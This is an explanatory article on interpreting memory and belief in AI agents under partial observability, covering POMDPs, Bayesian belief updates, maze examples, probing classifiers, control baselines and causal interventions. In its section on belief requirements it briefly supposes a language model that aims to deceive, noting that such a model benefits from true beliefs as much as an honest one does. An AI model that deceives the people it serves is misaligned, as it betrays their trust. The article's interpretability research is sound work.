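# Interpreting memory and belief states in AI agents under partial observability

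## What are memory and belief in an agent that cannot see everything?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses actions that change it. Examples include a delivery robot, a poker program and a language model filling in web forms. Most agents work under partial observability, which means that their current input does not reveal everything that matters for their decision. For example, if many corridors in a building look alike, the delivery robot can't determine its location from its current camera image alone. To choose well, an agent needs memory, which is what it keeps from earlier observations, and belief, which is its estimate of what it cannot see.

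Most modern agents are neural networks, which learn their memories and estimates in training rather than having them written by hand. Both end up as patterns in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to action. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does in terms of such internals. For agents, that means finding out what the network has stored, what it treats as true, and whether its actions depend on either. Decision theory specifies exactly what an ideal agent should believe at each step, so researchers can compare the network's internals with that standard.

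### The decision process

That account rests on the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers worked it out first. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected it to AI planning. A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the set of states the environment can be in;
- A, the set of actions the agent can take;
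- T(s'|s,a), the probability that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s,a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive;
- O(o'|s'), the probability of observation o' when the environment has arrived in state s'.

The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

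The agent receives an observation o, not the state s. Any fact about the environment it cannot currently observe is a hidden variable, such as which floor a robot is on or which cards an opponent holds. An agent that maps each observation straight to an action will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues call this "hardly a promising approach" for a robot among similar hallways. Some randomness helps because it can free the robot from endless loops, but memory helps a good deal more.

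Language agents can be described in the same way. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) and *Represented but Not Used* (2026) both treat a language model acting in an environment as a POMDP. The model cannot observe the underlying state directly, so it acts on the history of its interaction.

### The belief state, and why it is enough

Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent keep a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent could instead keep its whole history of observations and actions, but that history grows with every step. If it kept only the most probable state, a robot that is 51% sure which floor it is on would store the same thing as one that is 99% sure, although only the unsure robot has much reason to stop and read a sign.

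When the agent takes action a and then observes o', Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b'(s') ∝ O(o'|s') Σ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum over all the old states s predicts where the agent is now by moving the probability in the old belief to the states the action is likely to have led to. The factor O(o'|s') corrects this prediction by raising the probability of states that make the new observation likely and lowering the rest. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results are divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

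A corridor of four squares from the same paper illustrates both steps. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look identical. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, even though every square it has seen looked the same, because if it had started anywhere else it would probably have reached the goal or be about to.

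The belief state b is enough for optimal action because of the Markov property, which means that future rewards and observations depend on the past only through the present state. The agent's history improves a forecast only by helping to identify that state, and b already contains all the information the history gives about it. Two histories that lead to the same b therefore leave the agent with the same best choice. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write this as an equation between value functions, in which the most reward an agent can expect after a history depends on that history only through the belief computed from it. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

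Kaelbling and colleagues use the result to turn the problem into a fully observable one whose states are beliefs. The reward for action a at belief b is the average Σ b(s) R(s,a). Although this reward depends on what the agent believes, an agent that updates with the correct T and O cannot raise it by being overoptimistic, because its belief matches the true probabilities.

Computing b exactly requires the true model of the environment, including T and O. Lambrechts and colleagues note that even with the model, the calculation is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. Researchers can check a network's estimate against the exact belief in a small maze, but they have no exact belief to compare with for a language agent on the web.

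### A worked example

Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* introduced a small test of memory. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a sign shows whether the reward is up or down at the far end. It then moves along a corridor in which every square looks the same, to a junction that looks the same in every episode. The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong turn gives a reward of -0.1. The sign is always right, so the agent has to remember exactly one bit until it reaches the junction.

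Now make the signs unreliable. Suppose the agent passes several cues on its way, each of which independently points to the true side 80% of the time. The reward stays where it is, so the prediction step leaves the probability of "up" alone and only the correction does any work. The agent starts at 0.5. After one "up" cue its belief that the reward is up becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

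and after a second "up" cue

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

If the second cue points down instead, the agent's belief returns to its starting value, 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Each "up" cue multiplies the odds by four, and each "down" cue divides them by four.

Put three agents at the junction with different cues behind them. All three have the same current view.

| Cues on the way | Belief that the reward is up | Expected reward for turning up | Expected reward for turning down |
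|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 0.94 | 3.76 | 0.14 |
| up, down | 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| down, down | 0.06 | 0.14 | 3.76 |

The agent that saw two "up" cues should turn up, and the agent that saw two "down" cues should turn down. What they currently observe can't explain the difference, so it must come from something inside them or in their notes.

The agent with mixed cues has no reason to prefer either arm. One more cue would move its belief to 0.8 or 0.2 and raise its expected reward by 1.23, to 3.18, so it is worth giving up as much as 1.23 in reward to see it. The same cue is worth nothing to the agent at 0.94, because even a contradictory cue would only lower its belief to 0.8, and it would still choose the upper arm.

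Memory and belief differ in this maze too. "Up, down", "down, up" and no cues at all give the same belief of 0.5, though an agent might well remember which of these happened. A researcher could therefore recover a memory from a network, such as "the first cue was up", without finding the belief of 0.5.

An agent may also need less than the full belief. In this maze it could keep a running count of "up" cues minus "down" cues and never represent a probability. The tiger problem from Kaelbling and colleagues is a well-known example. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. The agent receives 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The best policy over a long run is to listen until one side has been indicated two more times than the other, then open the door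 on the opposite side. If listening is only 65% reliable, the difference has to be five, so the agent needs more memory when the evidence is less reliable. In both versions the agent can follow a small graph instead of tracking probabilities. Each node in the graph represents a range of beliefs and specifies an action.

Optimal behaviour does not prove that the agent holds the exact distribution b. It may instead hold a count, a coarse indication that it is sure enough, or a belief about only the variables that affect its reward. Bakker saw the last of these as a possible advantage of training a network directly on reward, because the network may learn to resolve what it cannot see only as far as this increases its reward.

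### Where memory can sit

A recurrent network carries information about the past in one vector, the recurrent state. At every step it computes a new vector from the old one, its last action and the latest observation: h_t = u(h_{t−1}; a_{t−1}, o_t). Lambrechts and colleagues point out that the belief update has the same form, b_t = f(b_{t−1}; a_{t−1}, o_t). A recurrent network therefore has a suitable structure for computing beliefs, but only experiments can show whether training for reward leads it to do so. *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) divides such an agent into a recurrent part that estimates the state and a layer on top that turns the estimate into an action. In the agents it studies, the hidden variable is which of several tasks the agent currently faces.

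Papers on this topic use "hidden state" with two nearly opposite meanings. Lambrechts and colleagues use it for the network's own vector. Bakker uses it for the part of the environment that the agent cannot observe, and the "hidden state space" in *Seeing Isn't Believing* also belongs to the environment. The two meanings need separate names, so we call the vector the "recurrent state" and the unobserved fact about the environment a "hidden variable".

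A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, works from its context, the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) it has received and produced so far. It has no recurrent state. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, and a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The model could recompute all of this for every new token, but in practice the software saves intermediate results in a key-value cache, which *AI Meets Brain* (2025) treats as the implementation of the model's working memory. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the model starts each new conversation in the same condition, with no memory of earlier prompts.

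A recurrent network that fails to carry the cue down the corridor cannot recover it. A transformer can attend back to the cue for as long as the cue stays in the context, so it doesn't need to keep a running estimate and may compute one only at the junction, if at all. The whole history is sufficient in the same formal sense as the belief state, but the model still has to infer the hidden state from it. A researcher looking for beliefs has to decide which layer and token position to examine.

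Memory can also sit outside the network. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a store in which the agent forms new entries from what has just happened, merges or discards old ones, and retrieves what seems relevant to its current observation. The store might be a text buffer, a database or a graph. The *Belief-State Engine* (2026) comes closest to the theory. It runs the Bayesian update in a separate module and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities as context for its decision.

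An agent can also write notes to itself. In an early example, *Learning Policies with External Memory*, the agent's actions include setting and clearing bits that it then receives as part of its input. In *PABU* (2026), a language model keeps a short text about its progress and acts on that instead of the ever longer transcript a standard language agent would use. *PABU* calls the text a belief state, although it is a written summary that leaves the distribution over states implicit.

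Anyone can read notes and stores, but the network must turn a note into activations before it can act on it, and it may misread or ignore the note. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) judges memory held in continuous internal states or in a model's weights to be generally harder to inspect, edit and trace back to particular observations. The weights do not usually change during an episode, so in the maze they would hold facts that apply to every run, such as that cues are right 80% of the time, and the activations would hold what happened on the current run.

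Researchers usually study activations with a probe, a small model they train to predict a chosen variable, such as which side the reward is on, from a network's frozen activations. The probe receives none of the network's input, so any information it has about a particular case must come from those activations. Further tests are still needed to show that the reading is meaningful.

### Three things called belief

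Suppose a language model walks the maze and receives the cues as text. After "up, up", the belief state gives a probability of 0.94 that the reward is up. This belief state is a probability distribution over a hidden variable, and anyone who knows the maze can compute it without examining the model's internals, or even without a model. A probe on the model's activations might give 0.7. This is a decoded belief, a variable that someone can read out whether or not the model uses it. The model might also treat the proposition "the reward is up" as true, so that its later reasoning and its turn at the junction depend on it. Papers use the word "belief" for all three. The model's stated belief is what it writes when asked, and it may not agree with any of them.

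The sense of belief as treating a proposition as true comes from philosophy. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism by which a model internally tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then uses the tag to produce its output. They set four requirements, which a representation can meet by degrees: it should be accurate, coherent (a model that tags a sentence as true should not also tag its negation as true), uniform across subjects, and used by the model. A belief decoded from a model can be accurate even if the model doesn't use it.

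Some critics reject the idea that language models have beliefs, on the ground that they only predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was optimised to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in many matters because doing so helped them reproduce. The reply seems right, but it shows only that a language model could track truth internally. Experiments are needed to find out whether any given model does.

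Philosophers also disagree about whether having a belief depends on what is inside the believer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), representationalists hold that a believer has an internal representation that plays a belief-like role, ready for use in inference and in choosing means to ends. Dispositionalists care about the pattern of actual and potential behaviour. They would credit an alien with beliefs about tax deadlines and field goals if it filed tax returns and followed football just as a human would, whatever was in its head. Neither camp would accept a probe result alone as proof of belief, because it doesn't show whether the representation plays the role that representationalists require or whether the agent has the pattern of behaviour that dispositionalists require.

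### Belief, goal and plan

Even a representation that the agent uses may be a goal or a plan rather than a belief. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, divide an agent's state into beliefs, desires and intentions, and illustrate the division with a system for managing air traffic. Its beliefs are about the likely state of the environment, such as a wind field for which it receives only scattered readings. Its desires, or goals, are to land one flight at 19:00 and the next at 19:01, and to keep the runway busy. Its intentions, or plans, are the course of action it has currently settled on.

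In a POMDP, the belief is b and the goal comes from the reward function R, which is part of the problem definition. Training on R does not guarantee that the network represents R or any other goal. Kaelbling and colleagues treat a plan as a mapping from situations to actions that covers what to do after each possible observation, because a fixed sequence of moves rarely runs as expected in an uncertain world. An ideal agent of this kind can work out the next action from b at every step, so it never has to store a chosen course of action. Rao and Georgeff argue for storing one anyway on practical grounds. The world changes while the agent deliberates, so reconsidering everything at each step takes too much time, but never reconsidering is dangerous.

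Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the distinction between beliefs and goals matters for safety. A system that believes an earthquake has occurred and one whose goal is an earthquake may represent the same proposition with different attitudes. A method that detects only the proposition cannot tell the two systems apart.

The T-maze has a milder form of this problem. An agent that believes the reward is up will also plan to turn up, so a probe trained on the reward's location could succeed by decoding only the planned turn. A small change to the task separates the belief from the plan. The cues now show where a lamp stands, and the agent earns a reward for reaching the lamp in half the episodes and for reaching the opposite arm in the other half. After two "up" cues, the agent's belief that the lamp is up is 0.94 in every episode,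 but the correct turn is up in only half of them.

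## How are memories and beliefs read out, and when is a reading evidence?

An agent's activations are unlabeled numbers. To find a memory or a belief in them, researchers usually start from a variable they already know, such as where the simulator put the reward, and test whether a probe can recover it. Fitting the probe is easier than interpreting its score, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

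### From recorded runs to a probe

Suppose the agent in the noisy T-maze passes two cues, each correct 80% of the time, and reaches the junction. The researcher runs the agent for several thousand episodes and saves its recurrent state at the junction in each one. If the agent is a transformer, the researcher also has to choose which layers and token positions to record activations from.

Each saved vector then needs a label. One choice is the true hidden variable, here the side the reward is on. Even a perfect reading of this agent would get only 80% of these labels right. The two cues agree in 68% of episodes and are right in 94% of those. In the other 32%, anyone who knows only the cues has to guess. A probe that reliably scores well above 80% on new episodes therefore points to a leak somewhere in the experiment.

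The other choice is to label activations with the exact belief, which is 0.94, 0.50 or 0.06 depending on the cues. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on symbols from a random process they had defined, so they could compute the ideal belief for every input sequence. Lambrechts and colleagues computed the belief in T-mazes with Bayes' rule. For a task with continuous positions, they approximated it with a particle filter, which represents a distribution by a set of sampled states.

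For labels that fall into classes, the standard probe is a linear classifier. It has a weight vector w_k and an offset c_k for each class k, and it turns an activation vector a into probabilities:

p(k|a) = exp(w_k·a + c_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·a + c_j)

For belief labels, the probe can be a regression that maps a onto the whole belief vector. Ridge regression chooses W and c to minimize

Σ_i ‖b_i − (W a_i + c)‖² + λ‖W‖²

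where i runs over the recorded steps. The penalty λ discourages large weights, which helps when the activations have thousands of dimensions and the episodes are few. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary regression that Shai and colleagues used.

There is reason to expect a linear map to work. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) points out that the probability of the next observation is linear in the belief, because it is an average over possible states weighted by the belief. Expected reward is also linear in the belief. In the maze, the value of turning up is 4.1b − 0.1, where b is the belief that the reward is up. If an agent computes this value correctly with a linear output layer, b must lie along some direction in its last layer of activations. However, a probe on that direction could equally be reading the value of turning up.

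Earlier in the network, the agent may keep a net count of cues instead. After three cues, counts of −3, −1, 1 and 3 correspond to beliefs of about 0.02, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.98. These four points don't lie on a straight line, so a linear regression onto the belief would leave errors. A linear regression onto the log odds would fit perfectly, because each cue adds or subtracts the same amount. Both regressions are worth trying before concluding that an agent lacks the information.

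A probe's score should come from runs that were not used to fit it, and ideally from unseen layouts. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 3,000 episodes of an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) held out whole runs of a language agent, because steps from the same run share context and a random split would put that context in both the training and test data.

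Mutual information measures the link between a recurrent state h and a belief b without assuming any particular form for it:

I(h;b) = Σ p(h,b) log₂ [p(h,b) / (p(h) p(b))]

The sum becomes an integral for continuous quantities. The result is zero when h and b are independent. With two cues in the maze, a recurrent state that determines b exactly shares 1.58 bits with b. A state that retains only the first cue shares 0.68 bits, so a positive value can come from a partial memory.

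Researchers cannot tabulate these probabilities for real activations, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network, T, to give high scores to pairs of h and b from the same history and low scores to mismatched pairs. The average of T over true pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over mismatched pairs, is a lower bound on the mutual information (in natural-logarithm units). The estimate may therefore be low because T was poorly trained. Even a high estimate does not show that the agent can use the information, since a scrambled copy of b would score as well as a plain one.

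### What each control rules out

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score means little until the researcher compares it with scores from the same kind of probe elsewhere.

One baseline is the same probe trained on the raw observation. At the junction of the T-maze it should score 50%, and a higher score would show that the observation reveals the reward's side. Sokoban is fully observable, so Bush and colleagues used this baseline to check whether their probes were working out the agent's future moves from the board. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the board. In a task with hidden variables, the whole history is a stronger baseline than the current observation. If a probe reads the belief as easily from the raw history as from the activations, the network has done little to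 make the belief easier to read.

An untrained network is another useful baseline. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes old inputs into its current vector, so the vector retains traces of the cues. Belinkov reviews studies in which even random features contained a good deal of decodable information. Only the difference in decoding performance between the trained and untrained networks is due to training. Shai and colleagues also fitted their regression at several points in training and found that its error fell gradually.

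Random labels test what a probe can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal representations of an English language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's slightly higher score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the model.

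Later work found problems with control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives a word the same label in every sentence, so "love" cannot be a noun in one and a verb in another. The paper argues that such a task rewards pure memorization and is nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control task accuracy dropped substantially on a randomly initialized model, so selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe.

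Researchers studying agents must also choose what replaces the word in such a control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in the reasoning. It probes states from a language model's reasoning to predict which will lead to success, and a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels are no longer tied to particular questions. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat this control. In the T-maze, a researcher could similarly shuffle labels among episodes with the same number of cues.

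Sun and Kazakov applied most of these controls to one agent, a language model that handles customer requests by calling software tools. Their probe predicted whether the output of an earlier call had supplied an argument to a later one. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true link above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the probe received | AUROC |
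|---|---|
| The model's residual stream | 0.869 |
| The same, with labels shuffled (average of 500 shuffles) | 0.491 |
| Only the positions of the calls in the run | 0.792 |
| Positions and activations from an untrained copy of the model | 0.738 |
| Positions, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| The model's residual stream, with a larger nonlinear probe | 0.866 |

The shuffled labels rule out luck and some kinds of leakage. They are a weak test of the effect of the probe's capacity, because even an enormous probe should score about 0.5 on unseen runs when the labels have no pattern. The row for the larger probe is a more direct test, and the extra capacity made no difference here.

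The positional baseline changes the result most, because call order alone accounts for about four fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing. The residual stream adds 0.08 over position alone and 0.04 over position and surface text combined. Both gains are statistically reliable, but much smaller than one would expect from the probe's 0.869.

### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang observe that if a representation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Suppose that in the lamp version of the T-maze, the agent's activations store the lamp's position and the episode's rule (lamp or opposite arm) in separate coordinates, and the agent has not yet combined them. A linear probe cannot recover the correct turn, because each fact alone leaves both turns equally likely and no weighted sum of the two separates them. A probe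 with a hidden layer can combine the two facts itself, so it can predict the correct turn even though the agent has not planned one.

Even a linear probe can compute something the agent never computed. If an agent only stores three cues in three coordinates, a linear probe can add them to get the log odds, although the agent never added them itself. Jiang (2026) makes a similar point in *Refit the Probe* about models that read brackets. Nesting depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so it is easy to read from any representation that keeps those two counts.

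In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) measured how much the choice of probe matters for memories of things out of sight. They studied FloWM, a learned world model that predicts what a moving camera will show in a room where six colored blocks slide and bounce off the walls. FloWM receives 70 frames, then predicts the next 70 given only the camera's movements. Its memory consists of five copies of a 33-by-33-cell map centered on the camera, one for standing still and one for each of four directions of motion. Each cell in each copy holds 256 learned features. The memory doesn't store the blocks' positions as explicit numbers, so a probe has to extract them.

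The single-cell probe applies one linear map, with 1,282 parameters, to each cell separately, so it can find a block only if the memory stores the block in the right cell. The convolutional probe reads the whole map and has about 7 million parameters for each block color, more than half as many as FloWM itself. Both probes must identify a block's exact cell, which random guessing would do less than 0.1% of the time. For blocks within the camera's field of view, the single-cell probe finds 95.7% and the convolutional probe 96.5%. For blocks out of view, the figures are 66% and 89%.

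About a quarter of the larger probe's successes out of view therefore depend on neighboring cells or on nonlinear combinations of features. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the probe computes part of the answer. They add that their two probes differ in both reach and capacity, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A linear probe over several cells, or a nonlinear probe on one cell, would help to do so. Bush and colleagues compared linear probes of different reach in Sokoban and found that one on a 3-by-3 patch did little better than one on a single square, which suggests that their agent stores its plan for each square at that square.

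The 89% is the better estimate of how much FloWM's memory contains, and the 66% of how much it stores in plain form. FloWM itself mixes neighboring cells and passes them through nonlinear layers, so it may be able to use information that the small probe misses. The choice of probe can also change how systems compare. A hand-built tracker that received nearly exact block positions found 91% of the blocks out of view, which is 25 points more than FloWM with the small probe but only 2 points more with the other.

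According to Belinkov, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the most complex probe for estimating how much information a representation holds, while other researchers prefer simple probes because they want information that is easy to extract. Reporting accuracy for a range of probe sizes gives both of these different quantities. Separating them is harder with tools that translate activations into text, because the translator is itself a capable model.

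### Changing something and watching the agent

A probe can also find information that the agent never uses. Belinkov describes experiments in which some property never varied in a model's training data, so the model had no reason to track it, yet probes could still learn to predict it. To show that an agent uses the information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

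The simplest intervention is to edit the input. If the researcher replaces the second "up" cue with a "down" cue, the decoded belief should fall from 0.94 to 0.5. The activations stay realistic because the network computes them all itself. But many change at once, so the researcher cannot tell which ones the turn depends on. Input edits can also help clarify what a probe reads. When Sun and Kazakov swapped one identifier in a tool's output for another valid one, the decoded links between calls changed very little (an effect size of 0.06). When they replaced the output with an empty result, the links changed much more (0.87). The probe seems to track how the calls depend on each other more than the specific values passed between them. Few of the swaps affected a value that a later call would need, so the contrast between the two edits is better evidence than the near-zero result alone.

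Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher might take a vector from a "down, down" run and insert it in an "up, up" run at the junction. If the agent then turns down, the turn depends on something the vector carries. Copying the entire recurrent state is called a memory transplant, which researchers have also tried in navigation agents. This method is powerful but coarse, because it copies the belief, the goal and the planned turn together.

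Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, a′ = a + αw, where w often comes from a probe and α sets the strength. Bush and colleagues took their probe's vector for "the agent will never step here", added it to the activations at the squares along a short route, and checked whether the agent took a longer one. They compared this with adding vectors of similar length from untrained probes, since any large enough change to the activations might disturb the agent. Steering succeeded less often when α was too small or too large. They attribute the drop at large α to activations leaving their normal range.

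Deleting a unit-length direction w from an activation a gives a′ = a − (a·w)w, which has no component along w. Many studies delete a probe's direction and use the resulting loss of performance to measure how much the model needed the information. Jiang tested this on small models that tracked bracket depth or whether the number of 1s so far was odd. After the deletion, a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so the information was still there. Even so, one model lost nearly a third of its task accuracy on brackets.

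Suppose an agent stores its belief twice and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy ruins the agent's performance if the agent also uses the first copy, and has no effect if it uses the second, but the belief is still stored in both cases. Jiang therefore deleted directions one after another until no linear probe beat chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random deletions of the same size. Information stored in nonlinear form could survive this procedure.

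A successful intervention can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that edited activations often differ from any the network produces naturally. In the maze, a patch might set the cue count to "strongly up" but leave a separate signal at "unsure", a combination that never occurs naturally in the agent. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that an edit can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive, although researchers dispute how often this happens. Later layers may also compensate for an edit and hide its effect.

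*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a good check for whether its edits change the model's stated confidence just by disrupting the network in general. It makes the same edits at a neighboring token position and measures how far each edit moves the activations. The edits moved the activations about equally far at both positions but had very different effects on stated confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The paper also uses five kinds of intervention that disturb the network in different ways.

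Edits that fail to change an agent's actions also need careful interpretation. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that transplanted reasoning text redirected a language agent's actions, while their activation edits had little effect. The agent may not use the information they edited, or it may have used another copy of it.

### When does a reading count as a belief?

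Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of their four requirements (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) is enough on its own, and they give examples of failures. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones and judged them only by accuracy. The probes scored over 80% on one set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

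Under partial observability, an agent's beliefs should be judged against the Bayesian posterior rather than the true state. After two "up" cues the reward is still down 6% of the time, and an agent that assigned "up" a probability of 0.94 has made no mistake on those occasions. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones but rejected the idea because reasonableness is much harder to test. That objection is fair for a language model trained on much of the internet, but not for a small POMDP, where the reasonable belief can be calculated exactly with Bayes' rule.

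A researcher can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Coherence is weak evidence that a probe reads the model's beliefs, though, because too many other properties are just as coherent, such as what most Westerners believe. The probe's design can also make its answers coherent. A linear classifier of the kind above always gives "up" and "down" probabilities that add up to 1, whatever is in the network. A better test fits separate probes for the two and checks whether their answers are consistent.

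Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because a belief stored differently for every subject would be hard to find. When a probe fails in new conditions, fitting a new probe in those conditions helps show whether the encoding has changed or the information is missing. In FloWM's memory, the information seems to be missing. A probe trained on the standard room and applied to the original model finds 73% of out-of-view blocks that move in ways the model's map copies allow, but only about 4% of the others. Training both the model and the probe on the new kinds of motion raises the second figure to at most 13%.

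Use is the hardest requirement to test, because what an agent does with a belief depends on its goal. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model that aims to tell the truth and a model that aims to deceive both benefit from true beliefs but behave quite differently. The kind of use also matters. In Sokoban, the agent's representations accurately predict which squares it will step on, and the agent acts on them. But they are plans rather than beliefs, since the predictions come true largely because the agent carries them out.

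In the lamp maze, a researcher can directly test whether a representation holds the agent's belief about the lamp or its planned turn by changing the representation from "up" to "down". If it holds the belief, the agent should switch from turning up to turning down when the lamp's arm is rewarded, and from down to up when the opposite arm is rewarded. If it holds the planned turn, the agent should turn down in both cases.

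Researchers can also test for beliefs using behaviour alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about a case from its answers to several prompts, then tests whether the model's decisions are coherent enough to be predicted from that belief. Its cases include screening for kidney disease and the hidden-role game Werewolf. This approach suits the dispositionalist view of belief. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein preferred to examine a model's internals, partly because they thought language models did too little for behaviour to reveal much. That reason is weaker for agents that take long sequences of actions.

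Their four requirements apply to a belief at one moment and don't specify how it should change over time. When some variables are hidden from an agent, that change is much of what a researcher wants to explain. In the maze, a researcher can compare the decoded belief with the exact one after every cue. For a language agent on the web, a researcher often knows only whether the belief should strengthen or weaken. For example, if the agent reads that a payment has failed, its decoded belief that the order went through should weaken.

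## Do recurrent agents trained only for reward learn to track beliefs?

In a small decision problem, researchers can compute the exact belief and check whether a recurrent agent trained only for reward learns to track it. The recurrent states of trained agents do contain a lot of information about the belief. It is harder to show that the agents use this information, or that the recurrent part of the network turns observations into a belief.

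### Belief information rises along with reward

Lambrechts and colleagues trained their agents by recurrent Q-learning. The network reads the history η of observations and actions and estimates Q(η,a), the highest discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a next. Training moves this estimate toward

r + γ max Q(η′,a′)

which is the reward r that follows the action, plus the discounted value of the best next action a′ after the extended history η′. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Nothing in this procedure refers to a belief.

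The experiments used five types of recurrent cell, with four training runs per type in each environment. The LSTM, the GRU and the simpler MGU have learned gates that control when memory is overwritten. The BRC and nBRC are bistable, which helps them hold a value for a long time.

In a T-maze with a 50-step corridor and a reliable sign, the belief covers the agent's position and the side the reward is on, which together have 102 possible states. A recurrent state that fully determines the belief therefore has log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits of mutual information with it. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. Mutual information and return had a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

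Position among the 51 squares accounts for 5.67 of those bits and the sign for only one, so an agent that counted its steps perfectly but forgot the sign would have 5.67 bits and still take the wrong turn half the time. An agent doesn't need its position to choose well in this maze, because it can walk until it sees the junction, but it does need its position to estimate Q. With a discount factor of 0.98, the reward of 4 is worth only 1.46 at the start of the corridor, so the right estimate depends on how far the agent has come. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires a richer summary of the history than the best policy does. Agents that learn a policy directly might therefore keep less information, although the researchers expect similar results for them.

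This maze tests memory, since an agent that remembers the sign and counts its steps can always determine the exact state. Other environments in the study add uncertainty. In one maze, the agent moves in a random direction on 30% of its steps. In Mountain Hike, the agent climbs a mountain with noisy steps and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Varying Mountain Hike also starts the agent facing one of four directions without revealing which.

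| Environment | What even an ideal agent is unsure of | Linear correlation of information and return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | Nothing | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | Nothing | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | Its position | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | Its position | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | Its position and direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

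Varying Mountain Hike is the best of these tests of belief, because the agent has to infer which way it is facing and act even though it may be wrong. The agent's return increased sharply as the information rose from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

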